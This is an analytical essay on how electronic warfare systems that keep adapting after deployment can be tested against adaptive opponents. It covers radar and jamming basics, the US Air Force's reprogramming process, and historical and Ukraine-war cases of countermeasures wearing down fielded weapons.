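# Verifying systems that keep adapting after deployment against adaptive adversaries

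## What it means to verify a system that will change

Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification. Most of their methods rest on the rarely stated assumption that the system put into use is the one they checked and that it will not change. Many systems do change, because their makers update them or because they adjust themselves while running. Some also face opponents who watch what they do and look for a way around it. A test result then applies to a version of the system, and a version of the opponent, that may no longer exist.

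Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals to detect, deceive or disrupt an opponent, and to protect one's own signals. EW equipment has been hard to test since the Second World War because each side faces an adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who observes what a system does and changes behaviour in response.

### Radars, warning receivers and jammers

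A radar sends out pulses of radio energy, picks up the small part that bounces back, and uses the delay to calculate the distance to the target. The strength of the pulse reaching the target falls with the square of the range. The echo also has to travel back, so its strength at the radar falls with the fourth power. An aircraft can therefore usually detect a radar well before the radar detects the aircraft.

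The radar warning receiver takes advantage of this. The US Air Force Academy course text *Reading — Electromagnetic Support* explains how it works. Thousands of pulses a second arrive from every radar in view, all mixed together. The receiver records each pulse's frequency, width, arrival time, direction and power. A processor sorts the records into groups that probably came from the same radar and calculates the interval between pulses in each group, which is the most informative measurement. It then looks for a match in a library of known radars. The same measurements also show what the radar is doing. If a 10-gigahertz radar shortens its interval from 1 millisecond to 0.1 while its direction holds steady and its power rises, it has stopped searching and started tracking.

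The library is necessary because an aircrew cannot tell which radar sent a pulse from its frequency and interval alone. Intelligence analysts have to link those measurements to a particular radar beforehand, using recorded signals. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call this way of identifying radars a "memory game". It worked well while a radar's hardware fixed the signals it could send. Newer radars generate their signals in software and can change them from one pulse to the next, so the library entry may describe signals the radar no longer sends. A radar may also spread its energy too thinly for the receiver to notice, or stay off until the last moment, so a quiet display is ambiguous, as USAFA warns its students.

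A jammer is a countermeasure, a device meant to make the opponent's system less effective. Deception jamming feeds the radar false echoes. Noise jamming, the simpler kind, buries the real echo, and USAFA's *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack* gives the arithmetic. For a jammer carried on the target itself, the ratio of jamming to echo inside the radar's receiver follows

J/S ∝ (jammer power × R²) / (radar power × σ)

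where R is the range, σ is the target's radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects), and each power includes the gain of the antenna. The R² comes from the one-way trip of the jamming against the two-way trip of the echo. It means that the jammer does best far away and loses its grip as the aircraft closes in. A modern radar can still track when the jamming is about 10 decibels (ten times) stronger than the echo. The range at which the ratio falls to that level is the burn-through range.

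An invented example shows how much a test result for the same jammer hardware can depend on what the opponent does. Suppose the jamming-to-signal ratio is 22 decibels at 100 kilometres, and the radar burns through when the ratio falls to 10. Each halving of the range lowers the ratio by 6 decibels, so burn-through happens at about 25 kilometres. That result holds only if the jammer concentrates its power on the one narrow band the radar is using. If the radar starts hopping between frequencies, most of that power lands where the radar is no longer receiving, and the jammer protects almost nothing at any range. The jammer's crew could respond by spreading the power across ten times the bandwidth, which hopping cannot escape. Only a tenth of the power would then fall in the channel the radar is using, and burn-through would move out to about 79 kilometres.

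### What a test measures

Verification means checking whether, in NASA's wording, "the product was done right", which requires it to meet every requirement in the specification. Validation means checking whether "the right product was done", and whether it serves its users in the environment where they will use it. A warning receiver could pass verification by identifying every radar in its library within the required time, but still fail validation because the opponent has fielded a radar that the library lacks.

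The other pair, developmental and operational testing, concerns who tests and where. The Defense Science Board (2024) describes developmental testing as aiming to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, and the National Academies add that typical military users operate the system and that the test "assesses when and where the system will work". It is harder to settle which adversaries the system should be tested against and for how long.

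It helps to write the problem down. Let P(s, o, e) be the probability that version s of a system does its job against version o of the opponent in environment e, where the environment takes in terrain, weather, civilian transmitters and so on. A test on day 0 gives an estimate of P(s₀, o₀, e₀). The user needs P(sₜ, oₜ, eₜ) at some later time t. The gap between them splits into three parts:

P(sₜ, oₜ, eₜ) − P(s₀, o₀, e₀)
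= [P(sₜ, oₜ, eₜ) − P(s₀, oₜ, eₜ)] (the system changed)
+ [P(s₀, oₜ, eₜ) − P(s₀, o₀, eₜ)] (the opponent changed)
+ [P(s₀, o₀, eₜ) − P(s₀, o₀, e₀)] (the environment changed)

The environment term is the most manageable, since testers can go to more places and test in worse weather. The opponent term requires a stand-in for an opponent who does not exist yet. For the system term, testers can always test the new version, but their standard tool is the regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as retesting with inputs for which earlier results are known. That compares sₜ with s₀ against the old opponent, so an update can pass every regression test and still be useless against the radar now in use.

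Repeating the full operational test whenever anything changed would deal with much of this, but no one has enough staff to do it. The United States has been cutting the office that oversees such tests. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, traces the cuts to an order of May 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in one fiscal year, though some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or ended. Staff also told the auditors of gaps in expertise in electronic warfare.

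### Three ways a system changes

How much a tester can do about the system term depends on what is doing the changing.

In the oldest arrangement, engineers change a fielded EW system themselves, which is called reprogramming. They can alter the mission data file, which is the table of known emitters and responses that the system consults, the slower-changing operational flight program underneath it, or the hardware. According to Vedula and colleagues, reprogramming takes anywhere from several weeks to years. The process is slow, but it suits testers because the system stays the same between changes, and they can examine each finished version before an aircrew relies on it.

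A mission data file is only a table, but its contents affect the aircraft's behaviour enough to need full verification and validation. Programmers told the RAND team that they sometimes write workarounds into the data to make the system do something its program does not yet support. A later program update may conflict with the workaround, so a test result applies only to the combination of data and program that the tester examined.

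Adaptive EW adjusts on board by following rules that people wrote beforehand. Vedula and colleagues describe a version with a decision tree on top of the lookup table. When a signal almost matches a known radar, and a damaged antenna or modified transmitter would explain the difference, the system accepts the match and revises its library in flight. Its rules stay the same as its behaviour changes during the mission, so a tester can read them, work out what triggers each one, and build signals to do it. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense treats hand-written AI of this kind as "just software" that presents nothing new for testers. That may understate the difficulty of testing a system with hundreds of interacting rules, though all of those rules exist when the system is tested.

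Cognitive EW uses machine learning on board to work out responses to signals for which it has no prepared rule. When the learning continues during use (online learning), the link between signals and actions is itself what moves. One can write this as

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ)

where xₜ is whatever the system receives at time t and U is the procedure by which it updates itself. The tester has s₀, U, the hardware, and any limits the engineers have imposed. The tester does not have the x's, because they have not happened yet.

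A learning system is as much a fixed program as a rule-following one. Both carry memory from one moment to the next, and a learner given the same inputs and the same random numbers will end up in the same state. This is part of the case for testing the learning procedure itself, which Karen Haigh, an engineer who has worked on embedded AI for three decades, makes in a recent talk (Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*). The two kinds of system still differ greatly in practice. An engineer who wrote forty rules can say what each is for, but nobody wrote the states that a learner will reach, and there are far too many possible histories to try.

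Copies of the same learner can also come to behave differently. Vedula and colleagues note that two aircraft with identical equipment could learn from different surroundings and then differ in whether they classify an emitter as a threat. They expect aircraft flying together to share data, and the differences to concern fine distinctions. Even so, a single approval would cover a fleet of systems that no longer behave identically.

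In *T&E of Cognitive EW*, Tate (2020) wrote that traditional operational testing is concerned with the system "as it is today". A system that keeps learning in the field needs periodic regression tests. It also needs predictive models of how the learning might change its behaviour, so that testers can judge the effectiveness of "the system it might become". Tate called this a new challenge. David Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, and prepared the briefing for the first workshop of a working group on testing cognitive EW. The briefing is mainly about the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use, and does not cover how to build the predictive models.

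Official procedure has not caught up with Tate's briefing, although the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI in US weapons, came out four and a half years later. It requires test plans to name the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. This is useful for scheduling repeat measurements, but it falls short of a forecast. The manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for it mature. The department's guidebook lists electronic warfare as one of the uses of reinforcement learning.

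### Why an opponent is worse than drift

Conditions change for every fielded system as new transmitters come on the air and antennas wear out. Haigh calls this kind of change "adversity", which cognitive radio and radar have to handle, and distinguishes it from the "adversaries" that cognitive EW has to handle.

Adversity does not depend on what the system does. That lets a tester treat the inputs as draws from some distribution D, which may shift over time (this is what people usually mean by drift), and performance is an average over it:

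Σ D(x) · p(s, x)

with p(s, x) the chance that system s handles input x correctly. An opponent who chooses the inputs turns the average into a minimum:

min p(s, x), over all x in X

where X is the set of inputs the opponent is able to produce.

A rare failure matters far more when an opponent can exploit it than when inputs merely drift. Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000 and handles the rest correctly, for an average score of 99.99%. If drift doubles the share of bad inputs, the score slips to 99.98%, and nobody notices. But an opponent who finds one bad input can send it every time, which reduces the score to zero. Testing may well have missed that input, because with inputs drawn at random, it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of hitting even one failure.

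Machine learning makes such failures harder to find. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that testers can't make such predictions for many learned models. A small change in input can cause a sudden change in output, and regions of poor performance can be scattered among regions of good performance rather than at the edges. The department's guidebook therefore asks testers to measure average performance with ordinary statistical designs, and to measure worst-case performance separately by searching for failures, using what they learn from each attempt to plan the next.

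Past experience is also a poorer guide against an opponent than under drift. Under drift, a rare input will probably still be rare next month, but an opponent's rare trick becomes common if it works, and once engineers have fixed it the opponent tries something else. In the notation above, o now changes in response to s.

Tate, by contrast, argues that if something can make your system fail the mission, you lose, whether the cause was the adversary, the environment or a teammate. This is surely right about consequences. But a tester with limited time also has to guess how often each failure will occur, and the cause matters a great deal to that guess.

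The assumed opponent should have realistic limits, though. A radar has to put some energy on an aircraft to track it. Opponents have budgets, and they know only part of what is inside the equipment they are trying to beat. So someone has to use physics and intelligence reports to decide what belongs in X, and the worst-case result is only as good as that decision. Systems that should have failed will pass if X is too narrow, and nothing will ever pass if it is too wide.

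The Department of Defense distinguishes evasion, a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, from data poisoning, tampering with the data used to train, validate or test it. For a system that stops learning before it enters service, these are separate attacks, and poisoning requires access to the developer's data. But a system that learns during the mission trains on the signals it receives, some of which the opponent transmits. The same signal can deceive the system now and change its later state, so the opponent partly determines sₜ, the one term in P that the defender seemed to control.

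## How opponents wear down a fielded system

An opponent needs time to react to a new system, and a test result stays useful for roughly that long. The reaction usually has four steps. The opponent notices that something is hurting them, diagnoses the cause, builds a counter, and spreads it to the places where the system operates. If each step waits for the one before,

L = t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(build) + t(spread)

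where L is the working life of that version of the system. The user then goes through the same steps from the other side, starting with noticing that the system has stopped working.

People notice a change sooner when the normal result is reliable. Gunners who believe that 70% of their shells hit should become suspicious after four misses in a row, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If only 10% normally hit, they need 44 straight misses to justify the same suspicion. They also learn nothing from shots that nobody observes.

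Diagnosis is much easier when the defender can examine the opponent's equipment. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones*, from August 2025, describes how one Ukrainian brigade does this. (An FPV, or first-person-view, drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies through video goggles.) After a drone that the brigade could not jam hit its troops, the head of its electronic warfare department had the drone's chip examined. The chip supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 megahertz, a much wider range than the drones were using, so a firmware update could move them anywhere in that range. The brigade now orders jammers for frequencies that Russian pilots have not yet used.

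How long a counter takes to build depends on whether it needs new settings, new software or new hardware. Distributing it can take longer than all the other steps. The Ukrainian company Kvertus estimates that covering the 1,300-kilometre front with its own network would take 6,000 jammers and 300 detection systems and cost about $120 million, of which it had raised a tenth. Delivered equipment may still not work if soldiers aren't trained to use it. Ukrainska Pravda reports that untrained soldiers have hidden jammers' antennas inside metal boxes, which block the signal.

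If each version works for L weeks, and the user starts on a replacement only after it fails and takes M weeks to field it, the system works L/(L + M) of the time. If L and M are both eight weeks, the system works half the time. If M is 26 weeks instead, it works 24% of the time.

### Window over Hamburg

British scientists knew by early 1942 that they could blind German radar with strips of metal-coated paper, which they code-named Window. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects strongly. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed guns, searchlights and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked. A bundle of about 2,000 gave an echo like a heavy bomber's.

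Britain waited more than a year to use Window, because its own air defences depended on radars with the same weakness and the strips were easy to copy. Germany had tested the same idea in 1942 and held it back for the same reason. Churchill approved Window in July 1943, when the German bomber force in the west was small, Britain's was large, and better British night-fighter radars were on their way.

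Bomber Command had lost about 6% of its aircraft on earlier raids against Hamburg. With Window, its losses on the four big raids of that summer were:

| Night (1943) | Aircraft sent | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

Part of the change in the last column probably came from the countermeasure wearing out within ten days. The strips lay all over the ground, so German engineers did not have to work out what the countermeasure was. The German air force was also already testing a partial answer, single-seat fighters whose pilots searched for bombers by eye over the target, in the light of fires and searchlights. It expanded them at once. But the fourth raid also flew into a violent thunderstorm, which brought down some of the bombers. Three weeks later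 a raid on Berlin lost 56 of its 727 aircraft, or 7.7%, though Berlin was also farther away and better defended.

Germany's more complete answer, a new night-fighter radar called the SN-2, took months to arrive. Its wavelength was over three metres, so the short strips hardly affected it. It was in wide use by early 1944, but British intelligence knew little about it until 13 July 1944, when a German crew mistakenly landed a fighter carrying one at an English airfield. Within about two weeks, British bombers were dropping longer strips. The British needed most of a year to diagnose the problem but only days to make and distribute the counter, because it was still just paper and foil.

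### The SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, they used a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, the SA-6, that Israeli pilots had never faced. Israel's warning receivers and jammers suited the pulsed radars of older Soviet missiles, which followed commands from the ground. The SA-6 homed on the reflection of a continuous radar beam that its launch unit kept on the target. Its launchers were also mobile, so target photographs went out of date within hours. On 7 October Israel attacked the Syrian missile belt, destroyed one battery and lost six Phantom fighter-bombers.

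Israel lost about 100 aircraft, roughly a quarter of its combat fleet, in under three weeks. About half of those losses came in the first few days. It is uncertain how many aircraft the SA-6 shot down, because pilots who dived to escape it flew into anti-aircraft fire. Israel did not find an electronic answer to the missile in time, but the army provided some of the relief by crossing the Suez Canal and overrunning missile sites.

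On 9 June 1982 the Israeli air force attacked 19 Syrian surface-to-air missile batteries, most of them SA-6s, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It destroyed 17 that day without losing an aircraft to them. Israel first sent in drones that looked like attacking aircraft on radar, and the Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired. Other Israeli aircraft located the radars from their signals and jammed them. Israel then fired missiles that home on radar signals and followed them with bombers.

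Over the nine years, Israel had taken all four steps, while Syria had changed little on its side. Syria's missile batteries were hard to attack largely because they could move, but many stayed in the same places for over a year after arriving in the valley in the spring of 1981. This gave Israeli drones plenty of time to record their positions and signals.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of electronic warfare. In 1982 Israel had newer fighters and airborne radar, and it chose when to attack, whereas in 1973 it was responding to a surprise attack on two fronts. Still, it is hard to believe that Israel could have gone from losing six aircraft while destroying one battery to losing none while destroying 17 without the decoys and jamming.

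### Using a technique now or saving it

Britain's dilemma over Window applies to any technique that loses value once an opponent has seen it. One response is the reserve mode, a way of operating a radar or other system that its owners hide in peacetime so that opponents cannot prepare for it. Crews might train for years on one set of frequencies and pulse patterns, then switch to another on the first day of a war. An opponent's warning receiver would have no library entry for the new signals, and the opponent would have to start the whole cycle again with the war already under way.

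Saving a technique has a cost, because it may go stale. Suppose it is worth V₀ if used now and V₁ if used in T years, and that in the meantime the opponent may discover it, invent it or replace the equipment it works against, at a rate h per year. Saving it pays if

V₁ × e^(−hT) > V₀

If h is 20% a year, waiting three years makes sense only if the technique would be worth about 1.8 times as much by then. If the opponent can copy the technique, the harm from the copy should also be subtracted from each V.

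That subtraction explains why Window became more attractive as German bombers became fewer. But Britain had no good way of estimating h. Germany already had the technique and its bombers could have used it first, so secrecy protected Britain much less than Window's opponents supposed. Meanwhile, Bomber Command lost 872 aircraft in the Battle of the Ruhr, between March and July 1943. Window would have saved only some of them, but the total suggests how many aircraft could be lost by waiting.

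Western governments were similarly withholding their more sophisticated precision weapons from Ukraine so that Russia and China could not develop countermeasures, according to a July 2024 press report reposted by Low (2024).

A hidden mode is also hard to verify. Its owners cannot transmit it in the open, where foreign ships and satellites could intercept it, so they know less about how it behaves among real transmitters, including their own. Russia had similar trouble in 2022 even with jammers that were not secret. *Electronic warfare* (2023), a magazine article on the jamming contest, reports that two days into the invasion Russia had to scale back its ground-based jamming because the jamming was disrupting Russian army communications. When Russian jets flew in pairs, one aircraft's jamming pod interfered with the other's radar. The opponent's testers also have to simulate modes that nobody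 has recorded.

### What the Excalibur figures can bear

Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS, has become a standard example of how fast an opponent can adapt, largely because of two figures. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Patt (2024) put the shell's "efficiency rate" at 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% after six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute and a former official of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, credits the examples to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in a footnote that cites no document and gives no dates or number of shells.

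Speaking to the subcommittee the same day, Patt gave the same two percentages but a different timescale for the fall, "a matter of a few months" (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*, 2024, hearing transcript). He also said that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three weeks before it needs reprogramming, although he had written about three months.

The other main source is confidential Ukrainian military assessments that The Washington Post obtained and reported on in May 2024. They put Excalibur's hit rate, counting hits that observers saw, above 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. The exact rate is unclear, according to the assessments, because crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and many went unobserved.

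Other reporting casts doubt on six weeks as the time from first use to failure. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* dates the first deliveries to March 2022 and the first failures to March 2023. The start date is uncertain because Washington did not announce the deliveries. They became public in September 2022, when The Kyiv Independent's *Bloomberg* (2022) relayed a Bloomberg report based on budget documents. According to the press report that Low reposted, the shells reached the battlefield in summer 2022 and the Russians started to adapt "within weeks", which is closer to Patt's account. The six weeks may describe something narrower, such as how long the shells kept working on one stretch of front after heavy jamming began there.

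The sources also disagree on the cause. The Ukrainian assessments attribute it to GPS jamming. *Electronic warfare* considers it more likely that Russia was jamming the radar fuze, which tells the shell when to explode. The difference matters for repairs because a better GPS receiver would not help a jammed fuze. The same article quotes a Western official in 2023 as saying that Excalibur was hitting its targets again, but The Washington Post reports that Ukraine stopped using the shells that year and that the United States stopped sending them.

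The low figure may also rest on very few shots. If one of 16 observed shells hit, the rate would be 6%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 30%. A front-wide average also does not show where the jammers are. If the shell still hit 70% of the time outside jammed areas and never inside them, an average of 6% would mean that about 91% of the shots went into jammed areas, and the fall in the hit rate would measure how far jamming had spread.

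The evidence supports a fall from over half to under a tenth within several months in 2023, probably after half a year or more of good results. Six weeks is an unsupported estimate of how long a precision weapon stays effective, and a retesting interval based on it could be wrong by a factor of eight.

The cycle of countermeasures and fixes is better dated for JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. The bombs reached Ukraine in February 2023, and their hit rate fell within weeks, according to the assessments in The Washington Post. An improved version arrived in May. Russia added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, though it stayed above 60% for much of the year. One simple part of the remedy, according to leaked American documents described in *Electronic warfare*, was to get a good GPS fix before the bombs left the aircraft.

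Some weapons lost effectiveness much more slowly. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) cites RUSI data in which the hit rate of GPS-guided GMLRS rockets fell from 70% in 2022 to 30% in 2023–24 and about 8% in 2025. The decline probably reflects both jamming and interception, because Russian air defences were also improving. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, also drawing on RUSI, adds that the right mix of weapons, reconnaissance and electronic warfare can raise hit rates again.

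The GBU-39, a small glide bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, hit nearly 90% of the time when dropped from aircraft, but a version launched from the ground failed. The manufacturer strengthened it against jamming, and Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine* reports 19 test firings before deliveries resumed in 2025. Even if all 19 hit, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true hit rate against whatever jamming the testers used was above about 85%.

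### Drones, jammers and fibre

The drone contest moves faster because both sides use cheap equipment that front-line workshops can modify. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) reports that Ukrainian and NATO experts at a conference estimated that upgrades were needed about every eight weeks. Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, said there that everything in his presentation would be obsolete in two months.

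The latest figures come from Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre and based on 38 interviews. Long-range drones now get major modifications every four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between. One interviewee describes the wider contest as changing weekly. That can't be compared directly with the 2023 figure of eight weeks, which was for a new version of the equipment, because a weekly change may be only a new tactic or setting. Molloy's figures are practitioners' impressions, which nobody has checked against a count of versions, but they suggest that the pace has not slowed.

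Much of the contest has been over radio frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Ukrainska Pravda describes one sector where half of them used 2.1 to 2.3 gigahertz. Units need more jammers to cover the wider range, and Molloy finds that they do not have enough.

Some drones avoid radio jamming entirely by unrolling a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video in place of a radio link. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and according to Molloy, Ukraine had copied them a week later.

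Copying the idea of a fibre-optic drone took days, but spreading it took a year or more and depended on factories. A manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, but the cable cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, 20 kilometres would have cost $40,000. Large-scale fibre production for drones began only in 2024–25. By January 2026 typical ranges were 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports give 40 to 50.

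Fibre has its own weaknesses. The spool is heavy, and the cable snags on trees, so pilots in wooded country fly slowly enough for soldiers to bring the drones down with shotguns. Both sides still fly many radio-controlled drones. One of Molloy's interviewees describes sending a single drone to destroy the jammer so that the others can follow under ordinary radio control.

Autonomy is another way around jamming. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, June 2026) describes a Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, that can continue to its operator's chosen target after the link fails. Russia has also used Starlink, a satellite link that Ukraine itself depends on. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) attributes much of the January 2026 rise in strikes behind Ukraine's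 lines to the Starlink terminals that Russian developers had begun using.

### Which cases reach the record

Most of what outsiders know about these contests comes from people with a reason to talk. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the failing weapons with The Washington Post wanted to publicise their army's needs, and Patt was urging Congress to speed up military software. Both motives favour stories of rapid failure, though they don't make the accounts false. A senior American defence official told the newspaper that manufacturers had sometimes supplied fixes within hours or days, but gave no examples.

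Successes are more likely than failures to stay secret, because publishing one shows the opponent what to work on. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* (June 2023) notes that exact figures for the effectiveness of Ukraine's extended-range JDAMs were not public "for understandable reasons". Weapons that governments kept out of Ukraine have no combat record there.

Uneven disclosure can badly distort estimates of how often techniques fail quickly. Suppose 20 of 100 techniques fail within three months and the other 80 last for years. If 80% of the quick failures become public but only 5% of the lasting successes do, readers will hear of 16 failures and four successes. They will conclude that 80% of techniques fail quickly, when the true share is 20%.

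Tests can also make an opponent's equipment look better than it is in the field. Jeff Fischer, a former US Air Force electronic warfare officer, told Breaking Defense that captured Russian jammers had performed superbly on American ranges, where well-trained crews operated them with good technical support. Tired, under-trained Russian crews got much less out of them in combat, at least early in the war. Some systems that seemed to survive Russian jamming in 2022 may have faced jammers that were poorly operated.

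## How electronic warfare systems are reprogrammed, and how long it takes

When an opponent changes a signal, the user remains exposed until someone fields a response. The US Air Force's standing procedure for producing one is code-named PACER WARE. Its governing manual, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (Department of the Air Force, 2021), divides the work into four processes: detecting a change, determining its impact, reprogramming, and delivering the result.

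### One change, from detection to delivery

Suppose a surface-to-air missile radar that has always sent its pulses 1 millisecond apart starts sending them 0.7 milliseconds apart. Warning receivers on American fighters no longer match it to anything in their libraries.

A squadron in San Antonio, Texas, may be the first to notice an unfamiliar radar signal. It runs software that compares intercepted signals with the known limits of each radar and flags those that fall outside. A pilot might also see an unknown emitter on the display just before a missile arrives. The pilot would report it after landing, and an electronic warfare officer could turn the report into an operational change request. Crews can also send these requests because they are moving to a new region or want the equipment to work better.

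The flagged signal might not reflect a real change in the radar, since the sensor that recorded it may have been faulty. The reprogramming centre, which writes the mission data, asks intelligence analysts whether the 0.7-millisecond interval is a real mode of that radar. It starts work before they answer, because the manual forbids delaying a change for threat validation. The rule saves time, but some of the work will be wasted, and a mistaken entry could occasionally reach the library. An opponent who knew about the rule could also transmit modes it did not intend to use in combat, to keep the programmers busy.

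Engineers then work out what the change does to each affected system, by analysis and laboratory tests. Together with the commands that fly the aircraft, they choose among five responses:

- take no action
- change tactics
- reprogram the mission data or the flight program
- change existing hardware
- acquire new hardware

Taking no action makes sense if the library entry already allows intervals down to 0.6 milliseconds, or if the affected aircraft never fly near the radar. New tactics might mean flying around the radar or attacking a different target. Units can also use new tactics while programmers work, because the centre sends them a message that describes the problem and recommends what to do in the meantime. Some units first learn of the change from this message. New tactics need no new software, so they are the quickest of the five responses to put into use.

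If the choice is new mission data, the centre writes the entry and tests it in the laboratory. The manual accepts three laboratory tests, which differ a good deal in strength: feeding artificial signals to a real receiver (hardware-in-the-loop testing), running a computer simulation, or doing a "critical analysis", which presumably means reasoning through the effects on paper. Engineers also check that the file works with the portable equipment maintainers use to load and test systems on the aircraft. Flight tests follow "if required".

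When an update changes what the aircraft transmits, testers must also check whether the new transmissions disrupt blanking, which briefly silences one device so that another can work without interference. Any new blanking settings must be released together with the update. In 2022, Russian jamming pods interfered with friendly radars, which suggests why this check is needed.

Finally, the centre posts the file on a classified network, with a message explaining the consequences of loading or not loading it. The major command, a top-level organisation such as Air Combat Command, then sends an implementation message, which the manual defines as "authorization, not direction, to load software". The wing's commander makes the final decision about which software to load, although a higher authority can order the wing to load it.

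Permission to load a file and the order to load it are probably separate because the people who know whether the file works may not know whether a particular wing should load it at a given time. A wing that will not meet the new radar gains nothing from the file and is exposed to any faults in it. A wing about to launch a large raid may prefer a familiar file with known gaps to a mixture of old and new files across its aircraft. The manual tells commanders in a theatre to consider how deadly the change is in their area, which forces are about to move, and the timing.

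This freedom means the fleet runs several versions at once. After a unit finishes loading a version, it has 72 hours to report which one it loaded. Without those reports, nobody could tell which test results apply to which aircraft.

### What an emergency changes

Every PACER WARE message carries one of three priorities.

| Priority | Typical circumstances | How the centre works | Goal after validation |
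|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Minor deficiency in normal operations | In the scheduled update cycle | None; the command sets a date |
| Urgent | Crisis | Ahead of other work, in normal hours | Flying units receive the change within 72 hours |
| Emergency | Combat | Around the clock | The centre releases the change within 24 hours |

These times are flexible goals. The command and the centre can negotiate a longer time for an urgent change, and the goal for an emergency change depends on how complex the change is.

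The time is counted from validation of the required change, which may come long after the opponent first used the new signal. In the manual, "validation" can mean either the analysts' judgement that a signal is real or the command's approval of a change request. Since work cannot wait for the analysts, the time is probably counted from the command's approval. If the missile radar had been using its new interval for three weeks before that approval, the centre could meet its 24-hour goal and still leave crews without a matching entry for 22 days, plus the time it takes to load the file.

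In an emergency, the Air Force sends mission data to the field before testing its compatibility with loading equipment. Laboratory testing is still listed for every priority, but the squadron has no assurance that its equipment will accept the file and not report false faults. This seems the right check to postpone, because crews can discover on the ground that a file won't load, but may not discover that it misidentifies a radar until an aircraft is in range. Changes to the flight program always go through the equipment tests first, even in an emergency.

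One weakness of the manual is that it counts critical analysis as a laboratory test, so an emergency file could meet its requirements without ever having run on a real receiver.

### Why the data is separate from the program

The split between mission data and flight program dates from the mid-1960s. According to Vedula and colleagues, engineers then had to burn software into memory chips, so they kept the data in a separate table that was quicker to replace. That reason has mostly gone, but the split is still useful because it limits how much testers have to repeat.

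Adding one radar to a library of 500 creates 500 new pairs of entries that the receiver might confuse, and testers can concentrate on those. If programmers instead change the matching rule in the flight program, the receiver might handle any of the 125,250 pairs in the enlarged library differently. The change could also affect parts of the program that have nothing to do with matching.

After a change to a flight program, testers have to repeat the security checks, the airworthiness certification and the regression tests of the whole system. Vedula and colleagues estimate that this takes several months to nearly two years, compared with hours for mission data. They blame the software's design, which on most aircraft prevents engineers from installing and certifying one function by itself, so a fix to one function requires retesting everything. The paperwork also differs, because the Air Force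 does not count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft.

Updating only the data saves time only if the existing program can interpret the new data. If the missile radar started varying its pulse interval at random, and the program could not represent a random interval, no table entry could describe the radar properly. Programmers would have to wait for a new flight program or write a workaround into the data.

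### How months of testing fit with updates in days

Vedula and colleagues did their research in 2021 and published it in 2023. They asked the people responsible for each step how long it took in the best, average and worst cases. They did not time the steps, so the figures below are experts' estimates.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
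| Process it | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| Analyse it | Real time if automatic, otherwise 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share and archive it | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Assemble intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write mission data | Within 1 week | 6 months | Intelligence never found |
| Write a flight program | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
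| Developmental and operational testing | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Load it on aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The rows don't add up to a total, because some steps are per signal, some per emitter and some per update. The testing row is also confusing, because it gives nine months for the best case, which the RAND team defined as an emergency update to mission data for a single radar or jammer. That figure makes sense only if the row describes flight programs. The surrounding pages support this reading, since they attribute the months to security and airworthiness checks and say that mission data tests take hours.

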